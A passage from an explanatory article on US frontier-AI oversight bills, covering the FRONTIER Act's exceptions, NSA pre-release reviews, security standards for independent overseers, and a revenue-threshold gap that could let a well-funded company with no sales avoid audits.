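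In November, Representative Josh Gottheimer made a milder form of this argument, saying that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He used it to ask for more oversight, so secrecy can be a reason to change who inspects a developer without being a reason to exempt it. His bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

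The FRONTIER Act has two narrower exceptions. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, so an IVO wouldn't have to judge what the military might do with a model. A developer that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons can also delay its public report, as long as it gives the report to Commerce first. Neither exception exempts a very large developer from having an IVO, so the bill as introduced avoids the two-tier system.

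Leicht would rather have governments hold private overseers to strict security standards than exempt developers from oversight. But he warns that expensive standards would make it hard to start a new oversight body. Existing bodies would face less competition, and officials could control which ones survive by deciding which are secure enough. Sealed tests like AVERI's might lower the cost, because an overseer that never holds a model's weights has less to protect.

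### Protecting newcomers without missing the dangerous ones

Strict rules may also protect established AI companies. A September paper that Bogen co-wrote warns of "regulatory moats", meaning rules that incumbents can afford but challengers can't. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, addressed this kind of worry in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, saying the bill covers only a handful of companies and not start-ups. The thresholds support his claim, because a company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford an IVO.

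But the thresholds would miss a company that raised $20 billion, sold nothing and used its AI only to build better AI. It wouldn't have enough revenue to count as large, let alone very large, so it would need no safety framework, yearly audit or IVO. It would have to report serious incidents, and the secretary could stop it if a catastrophe was imminent, but no outsider would be able to notice the danger early.

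Today's leading developers couldn't escape this way, since they already have billions of dollars in revenue. A newcomer that expected to transform the economy might well delay sales. Congress could close the gap by counting only computing power and spending, which would still exempt almost every start-up.
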